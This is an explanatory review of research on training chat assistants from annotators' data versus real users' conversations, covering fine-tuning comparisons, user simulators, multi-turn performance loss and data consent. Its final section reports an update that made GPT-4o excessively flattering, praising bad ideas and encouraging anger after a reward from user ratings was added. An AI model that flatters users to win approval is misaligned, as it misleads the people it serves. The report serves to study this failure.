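LMSYS-Chat-1M fine-tuned the same base model on two subsets of its conversation log. One subset contained conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the other contained conversations with open models, selected using visitors' votes. The model trained on the first subset scored 6.03, and the model trained on the second scored 5.86. Real users wrote the prompts in both subsets, so the comparison mainly shows which replies are better to imitate, although the prompts also differed.

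Later work shows how much the replies can matter. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts. They then fine-tuned six copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 250,000 conversations from a different one of these models. The copies' scores ranged from 6.03 to 6.86 on MT-Bench and from 13.4% to 41.0% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers an assistant's answers to a reference model's.

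Changing the replies to WildChat's prompts moved the MT-Bench score by 0.83, about nine times the 0.09 gap between the WildChat model and Llama 2 Chat. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Feuer and Hegde used a newer base model and a different judge. Still, the WildChat model and Llama 2 Chat learned from different replies, so the gap between them is very weak evidence about the effect of prompts.

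Training on old replies can make a newer model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, on the replies in a selection of WildChat conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, although its creative-writing score rose from 8.0 to 12.6. The prompts came from real users, but many of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer a good model to imitate.

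### Annotators' datasets and shared conversations

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the most direct early comparison of annotators' data with real users' data. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on one dataset at a time. The table shows five of their twelve datasets. The last column uses the original AlpacaEval, which compared each model with an older OpenAI model, so its percentages don't match those from the later version.

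| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Mean tokens per reply | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Real users | ChatGPT and similar models | 357.8 | 70.5% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | A model | An older OpenAI model | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | A model | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1% |

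Models trained on ShareGPT, which contains real users' prompts, perform much better than those trained on OpenAssistant or Dolly. ShareGPT is also the largest of the three datasets, with about 169,000 examples against 35,000 and 15,000, and has the longest replies. Across the datasets, the number of different tokens in a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its AlpacaEval score.

The two Alpaca datasets give a better idea of the cause because they contain the same 52,002 prompts. GPT-4's replies raised the score by 41 points, more than three times the gap between ShareGPT and OpenAssistant. Dolly's poor score therefore doesn't show that Databricks employees wrote bad prompts. Replacing their brief answers with GPT-4's might have produced a far better result.

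The ranking also changes with the test. On questions in several languages about a given passage, LLaMA scored 46.5 after fine-tuning on Dolly, compared with 33.4 on OpenAssistant and 30.5 on ShareGPT. Dolly's many tasks with a passage may have helped, but LLaMA had scored 43.2 before any fine-tuning, so OpenAssistant and ShareGPT evidently made it worse at this task. Wang, Ivison and colleagues saw clearer effects of coverage on other tests, such as school mathematics, where fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples raised the score from 14.5% to 40.0%, while ShareGPT raised it only to 27.0%.

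AlpacaEval is also not a neutral test for comparing models trained on annotators' prompts with models trained on real users' prompts. Annotator projects supplied nearly two-fifths of its 805 prompts, with 188 from OpenAssistant's evaluation set and 129 from Anthropic's.

### A chatbot that learned from its visitors

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot trained on crowdworkers' dialogues, to adults in the United States. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version, BlenderBot 3x, trained with about 227,000 of these users' conversations. When both versions continued a sample of 213 real conversations, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of the original's.

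Visitors also seem to have liked the new version more. They gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the original.

Besides changing the source of the conversations, the researchers labelled the chatbot's old replies as good or bad, trained it to avoid the bad ones, and repeated the process three times. Experiments with a smaller version give some idea of how much each change contributed.

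| Training data for the smaller chatbot | Replies the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| Original data | 83.3% |
| Original data and more public dialogue datasets | 82.9% |
| The above, with all the chatbot's replies to visitors | 84.2% |
| The above, using visitors' thumbs up and down | 85.1% |
| The above, using labels from the reward model instead | 90.4% |

The extra public datasets, which included Anthropic's helpfulness data, didn't help. Xu and colleagues suspect they were too unlike the visitors' conversations. Adding the visitors' conversations alone didn't help much either, and most of the improvement came with the reward model's labels. The same reward model also scored the results, which gave a chatbot trained on its labels an advantage. Measured by overlap with expert-written replies, the smaller chatbot improved only from 16.5 to 17.5.

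Annotators still had an important part in this training, and their judgements can evidently work well with real users' requests. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgements, mostly of visitors' conversations, was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one trained on 94,428 of the visitors' own thumbs up and down. The test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers also supplied its correct answers, but visitors sometimes clicked carelessly or tried to mislead the chatbot.

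The largest change was in the safety classifier, a separate model that detects unsafe messages. Its F1 score on visitors' conversations rose from 51.42 to 98.44 out of 100 after the researchers added labelled examples from the public website. Its score stayed at about 80.5 on one crowdworker dataset of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and fell from 86.21 to 78.71 on another.

This suggests that crowdworkers had missed some kinds of unsafe conversation, but the figures make the problem look worse than it is. The original classifier had been running on the website, where it blocked the unsafe replies it recognised. Only the ones it missed remained in the data, so it was bound to do badly on them.

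### Learning from what users say next

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to use real users' follow-up messages instead of imitating the old replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a yes or no to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in the original reply:

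$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is a token in the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. If the complaint makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write that token in future, without anyone having to label the reply as good or bad.

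The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained signs of feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A random selection of the same size raised it only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the score on mathematics and coding. Both selections came from real users, so real users' conversations vary in how useful they are for training.

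The values of $A_i$ were close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the reply, as when a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4. A model trained with this method would therefore learn almost nothing when an annotator changes the subject after running out of things to say, or when a real user moves on to another task.

Jin, Xu and colleagues tested separately how useful users' requests and follow-ups are for training. They kept WildChat users' messages but had Llama 3.1 8B write new replies. In one version, the model used the user's follow-up to revise an unsatisfactory reply and was then trained to prefer the revision. In another, it wrote a second reply without seeing the first reply or the follow-up. A judge model then compared the trained assistants' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's earlier conversations into account.

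| Llama 3.1 8B | Wins over ChatGPT's original replies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained without seeing follow-ups | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on revisions that used follow-ups | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement appeared without the follow-ups. They added 5.7 points on conversations with WildChat's users but hardly affected AlpacaEval, where each conversation has only one prompt. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval might wrongly conclude that the follow-ups were worthless.

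The same team found that training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only ten. This is relevant to annotation projects in which a few workers write most of the dialogues, although the people in this study were real users rather than annotators. The ten heavy users may also have differed from the rest in ways other than their number.

Real users' messages were much more useful for training when a reward model filtered out poor examples. Training on revisions improved results by 23.4 points on the WildChat test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The judgements behind the reward model therefore still influenced which real users' messages the assistant learned from.

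Users don't always reward good behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that people sometimes praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat follow-ups, describes users complaining about proper refusals. Paid annotators might judge these replies more accurately because they don't want the forbidden answer themselves.

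A reply rewritten to address a user's complaint may not be a better answer to the original request, even if the complaint is reasonable. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite replies that LMSYS-Chat-1M users had disliked, once with the user's complaint and once without. A reward model given the complaint scored the version that used it higher only 48% of the time. Given only the original request, it did so 19% of the time. Users often ask for something that wasn't in their first message, such as labels on a chart, and a reply that includes it may look odd to someone who has read only that message.

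In training experiments, using complaints from users improved performance on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench, a set of harder tasks from WildChat's users. Training with real users' feedback therefore doesn't guarantee better performance on real users' requests.

### Training against a simulated user

The user wrote each stored follow-up in response to one particular reply. If the assistant in training writes a better reply, any complaint in that follow-up no longer makes sense. If it makes a new mistake, the log doesn't show how the user would have reacted. A user simulator can respond to whatever the assistant writes, but may not respond as a person would.

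Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how misleading this can be. For an assistant $\pi$ and a conversation of $H$ turns,

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are the total rewards the assistant can expect with real and simulated users, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. The term $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's reactions differ from real users' at turn $i$. Early differences count most, because they affect everything that follows. If a simulator accepts a bad edit that a person would have rejected, the rest of the conversation builds on the wrong text.

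Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\delta_i$ is 0.02 at every turn. The gap is then at most 0.30 over five turns and 1.10 over ten, or 6% and 11% of the largest possible reward. The real gap may be much smaller. The researchers derive a similar upper limit for training on fixed logs, where the gap comes from the difference between the assistant's replies and the stored ones.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) is the best-controlled experiment on the user's side of the conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. Both received goals from WildChat conversations, such as rewriting a text more concisely.

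The researchers also tried a role-playing simulator that began with a real WildChat user's opening message and generated only the follow-ups. They tested all the assistants on WildBench by comparing two at a time and checking which satisfied more items on each task's checklist.

| Simulator used in training | Opening message | Follow-ups | Wins over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Role-played | Role-played | 55.4% |
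| Role-playing with real openings | Real | Role-played | 59.9% |
| Learned from WildChat | Learned | Learned | 68.4% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the prompts, because only the source of the opening message changed. Real openings helped modestly. The assistant trained with them beat the one trained with role-played openings 55.2% of the time in a direct comparison.

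The assistant trained with the learned simulator beat the one trained with real openings 60.0% of the time. Learned openings are unlikely to be more realistic than real ones, so most of this advantage probably came from the follow-ups. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-organised messages, while the learned simulator more often withheld information or was ambiguous. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger learned simulator did, raising its wins over the untrained assistant to 75.0%.

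WildBench favoured the learned simulator somewhat, since both came from WildChat, so the researchers also had 283 people compare the assistants, with at least 90 people for each pair. Participants chose a writing task from a list, answered preparatory questions, and chatted for at least five turns, picking the better of two replies each time. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator. Training with the role-playing simulator hardly helped, since that assistant beat the untrained one only 50.6% of the time.

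These participants were recruits with suggested tasks, like many annotators, so training on real users' habits helped even an assistant that would talk to recruits. However, the role-playing simulator was a model, and a person playing a user might have been far more realistic. Suh, Raj and colleagues also didn't change what the simulated users wanted, so their experiment didn't test what happens when annotators' requests differ from real users', for example by including too many for recipes and too few for help with leases.

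The benefit also depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the learned simulator satisfied a larger share of checklist items than the one trained with the role-playing simulator, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. One possible reason is that a short story may need several rounds of revision with a user who can't quite explain what is wrong, while the answer to a sum doesn't depend on how the user asks for it.

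## What deployed assistants meet that annotators seldom supplied

People who use an assistant for their own purposes leave out details, paste in whole documents, talk about their troubles and come back the next day. Annotators seem to have done these things less often. Assistants have sometimes handled them badly, though this doesn't prove that the gap in the training data is the cause. Researchers have tested the first situation, in which a user reveals a need bit by bit, far more thoroughly than the others.

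### Needs revealed bit by bit

An annotator who invents a task can decide what it involves before typing, while a real user may discover what they want only by reading the first reply. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used a model to list everything that WildChat users asked for over a whole conversation. In conversations of two to six turns, the opening message contained an average of 56% of what the user asked for.

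No one seems to have calculated the same figure for annotators. Meta's annotators had longer conversations than the users in either public log, so annotators' data didn't lack follow-ups. If it lacked anything, it was probably opening messages that left out an important detail.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured the effect of giving details late. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, including programming, arithmetic and summarising tasks, and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one further piece per message.

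The researchers simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by 39% on average when the details came in pieces across several messages. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording did little harm.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times. If $S$ is the set of scores from those attempts, from 0 to 100, then

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

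Aptitude is roughly the score on a good attempt, and unreliability is the gap between the scores on a good attempt and a bad one. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task, but a user couldn't count on them to do it.

The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi tried two remedies on the four tasks with clear right answers:

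| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeating all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered a little over half of GPT-4o's loss. The final message contained all the information GPT-4o needed, but it still scored 14 points lower than when the conversation began with that message, so the earlier exchanges evidently did some harm.

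These conversations are artificial. Few people give out one fact at a time, and a real user might object to a wrong answer instead of supplying the next fact. But the simulated users also never changed their minds and always had enough information to solve the task, so Laban and Hayashi think the losses in real use are probably larger. In a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

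### The same test on newer models

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method but reported losses in points out of 100, which aren't directly comparable with those percentages. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

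They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling other software but fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because the model had lost useful drafts.

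In a check on 40 conversations with one model, replacing the assistant's earlier replies worked much better than just trying again, which might have changed some answers by itself. Those earlier replies can therefore cause failures even when the user's messages stay the same.

Other tests suggest that the size of the problem depends on the system. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that assistants that look up documents generally became less accurate over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the model judging the answers lacked some of the earlier evidence, so the test doesn't show how much of that drop the conversation caused.

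*Found in Conversation* (2026) gives the best evidence that training is why models do worse when details arrive in pieces. Its method taught several open models to handle this and recovered 75–100% of the lost performance on arithmetic problems. Other kinds of task needed only a little more training. The models evidently had the ability, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to use it when details came in pieces.

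Annotators' prompts may have been too complete to teach this. But developers also train models on many self-contained problems with answers a program can check, and that could produce the same weakness. The experiment shows that the right practice helps, but not which part of the original training caused the weakness.

### Simulated users and people

*Flipping the Dialogue* made the simulated user more like a real one by training a model on WildChat users' messages. This simulator and GPT-4o each played the user in 650 conversations about programming or arithmetic, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the simulator did.

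That is a large drop, but it may not all come from realistic wording. The WildChat-trained simulator conveyed only about three-quarters of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands much more often, such as banning Python's built-in `max` and `min` functions. Real users do both, but an assistant can't be blamed for failing a task when the user never supplied a necessary fact.

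In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 user simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with general-purpose models playing the customer. The models were more polite than the people and tended to give more details up front.

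Assistants succeeded less often with simulators built specifically to imitate people, including the one from *Flipping the Dialogue*, than with actual people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. *Flipping the Dialogue* may therefore have made GPT-4o look worse than it is, while general-purpose simulators seem to make assistants look better than they are.

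The people in this study were playing assigned customers, so the success rate with real ones could be higher or lower.

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so developers who rely on them may miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

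Gul and colleagues have since built a better simulator, UserLM-2.0, by rewarding a model for conveying the task and sounding like a WildChat user. They counted a conversation as valid if it sounded natural, covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly and avoided basic errors.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Conversations that passed as natural | Average share of the task conveyed | Valid conversations | Median words per requirement |
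|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to play a user | 10.2% | 79.7% | 6.7% | 83 |
| Simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* | 50.2% | 64.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 71.8% | 88.0% | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real WildChat users | 100% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 34 |

Even UserLM-2.0 used far more words than people to convey each requirement. The naturalness test was also lenient, because a conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as real. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for real ones. On tasks with seven requirements, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real users'.

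Simulators are still a cheap way to find weaknesses, but an exact score from simulated conversations, such as 57.4%, is a poor estimate of how often an assistant will fail real users.

### Long pasted material

Annotators seldom paste in long documents because reading them is tedious, as Meta found with Llama 3. Datasets that take their prompts from real users can lack long documents too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* took its prompts from logs but limited each conversation to 2,000 words, which would exclude many contracts and reports.

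Assistants have had trouble with long material. In one of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, models had to summarize about 20 documents, tens of thousands of tokens in total, with citations. Even when the whole instruction came in one message, the best model scored only 31 out of 100 for coverage and correct citation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

There is no good evidence that a shortage of annotators' examples caused this. Long inputs are difficult for models in general, and the models may have trained on plenty of long documents from other sources. The documents in this test were also a prepared collection, whereas a real user might paste an email thread with the same signature repeated twelve times. Researchers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model on equally long inputs, one on tidy documents and the other on material users pasted.

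### Emotional and sexual conversation

Annotators may avoid intimate subjects while at work, and developers often rule out sexual or personal material. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) told annotators to skip any conversation that contained names, addresses or similar details and to flag unsafe content.

The most serious conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that means hundreds of thousands of people or more. At the same rate, one or two of 1,000 annotators might have such a conversation in a given week, and they would be unlikely to have it while working.

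OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI said the effect of safety training can fade as a conversation grows, which could happen whoever wrote the training data. A lack of suitable training data is also a plausible cause, because annotators' dialogues were much shorter than the conversations OpenAI described. OpenAI then worked with over 170 mental-health experts and reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies. Experts can therefore make up for some of what ordinary annotators leave out, even when the model isn't trained on the conversations of people in crisis.

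Sexual requests are common in the public logs and rare in most annotators' data, but failures in handling them are harder to define. A refusal may annoy an adult who wants help with a love scene and still be what the developer intended. Changing the prompts annotators write wouldn't settle what the assistant should do.

### Relationships that last for weeks

Someone may talk to an assistant every evening for months, and the assistant may retain details from earlier conversations. An annotator might use a model for just as long, but usually starts each task with a new invented problem. Choosing the better of two replies also can't show how someone will feel about the assistant after months of use.

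When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it discovered how attached people could become to a model. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The problem was mainly that OpenAI hadn't anticipated what users valued, rather than a fault in any one reply.

In the 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with outside researchers, people who used ChatGPT more each day also tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers didn't control how much people used it, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavier use as well as a result of it. The trial also didn't compare assistants trained on short relationships with assistants trained on long ones, so the idea that annotators' brief dialogues contribute to dependence is only a hypothesis.

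### Why the mismatch may matter less than it seems

Assistants can do many things that annotators never asked for. InstructGPT sometimes did so in other languages, and current models generalise far better. A model doesn't need a training example about a leaking dishwasher if it can combine what it knows about plumbing with what it has learned about answering questions.

Live chats with annotators are also a smaller part of training than they were in 2022. Models now write most example answers, and developers use automatic checks to reward correct mathematics and code. Developers still need people for work that a program can't easily check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring specialists to produce data in 2025, but many of those specialists may judge replies without playing a user.

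Data from real users' prompts doesn't always show replies getting much worse in longer conversations. In *HelpSteer2*, annotators rated replies slightly less helpful when the conversation had more turns (a correlation of −0.05). That is hard to reconcile with the 39% drop Laban and Hayashi found, unless most of the users in *HelpSteer2* had supplied the important details early. The ratings also measure how helpful a reply seemed, while Laban and Hayashi usually checked whether it was right.

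The strongest evidence that the mismatch affects how assistants perform comes from experiments that changed only the user's side of training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, that change improved small assistants, mainly on writing and other open-ended tasks. There is no comparable evidence for long documents, emotional crises or relationships.

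### Real users' prompts with paid judges

Developers can avoid invented requests by taking prompts from logs and paying annotators only to judge the replies. Over 95% of *HelpSteer2*'s prompts came from ShareGPT, and about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* expanded the approach to 40,476 examples and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions. It required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code.

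These datasets contain real prompts, but not in the proportions in which users send them. *HelpSteer2* removed prompts with code or in languages other than English because its annotators couldn't judge them. It sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled each topic equally, so a rare topic could supply as many examples as a very common one. It also gave extra weight to the most complex prompts.

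Some of the annotators' influence also returned through the assistant's replies. Like *HelpSteer3-Preference*, *HelpSteer2* replaced the assistant's earlier replies in longer conversations. *HelpSteer2* generated the new replies with a model trained on OpenAssistant's and Anthropic's dialogues.

Annotators who judge other people's requests still have to guess what the writer wanted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* dropped examples on which annotators strongly disagreed, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or an annotator had missed something important. This makes the judgements more consistent but may remove requests whose best answer depends on who is asking.

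Another solution is to recruit people to use a model for their own work. Researchers have published several small collections of this kind, such as *ThoughtTrace*, but developers have disclosed little about how much they use the method.

### Training on customers' chats

A company with a popular assistant can also train on its customers' conversations. OpenAI uses chats from individual ChatGPT accounts unless people opt out, but doesn't use business customers' data by default. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

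In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with free and individual paid accounts whether it could train on their new or resumed conversations. It had previously not trained on most consumer chats. It keeps the data for up to five years if users agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. The change didn't apply to its business services. The permission switch was already on when existing users saw the request, so some may have agreed without much thought.

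A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people they write about. A person who wants help answering their brother's message may paste in his medical news. Developers can remove names, but the remaining details may still identify him. Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained directly on users' messages may repeat private information.

Customers' chats also contain abuse and requests for forbidden help, so developers have to filter them. A strict filter could remove chats in which users describe abuse along with those in which they commit it. The training data would then lack some of the difficult conversations that were a reason for using real chats.

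Real users' approval can be a poor guide to whether a reply is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant but regret believing it a month later.

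Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results, a decision it later called a mistake. The testers had noticed a problem that real users' ratings had helped to create.
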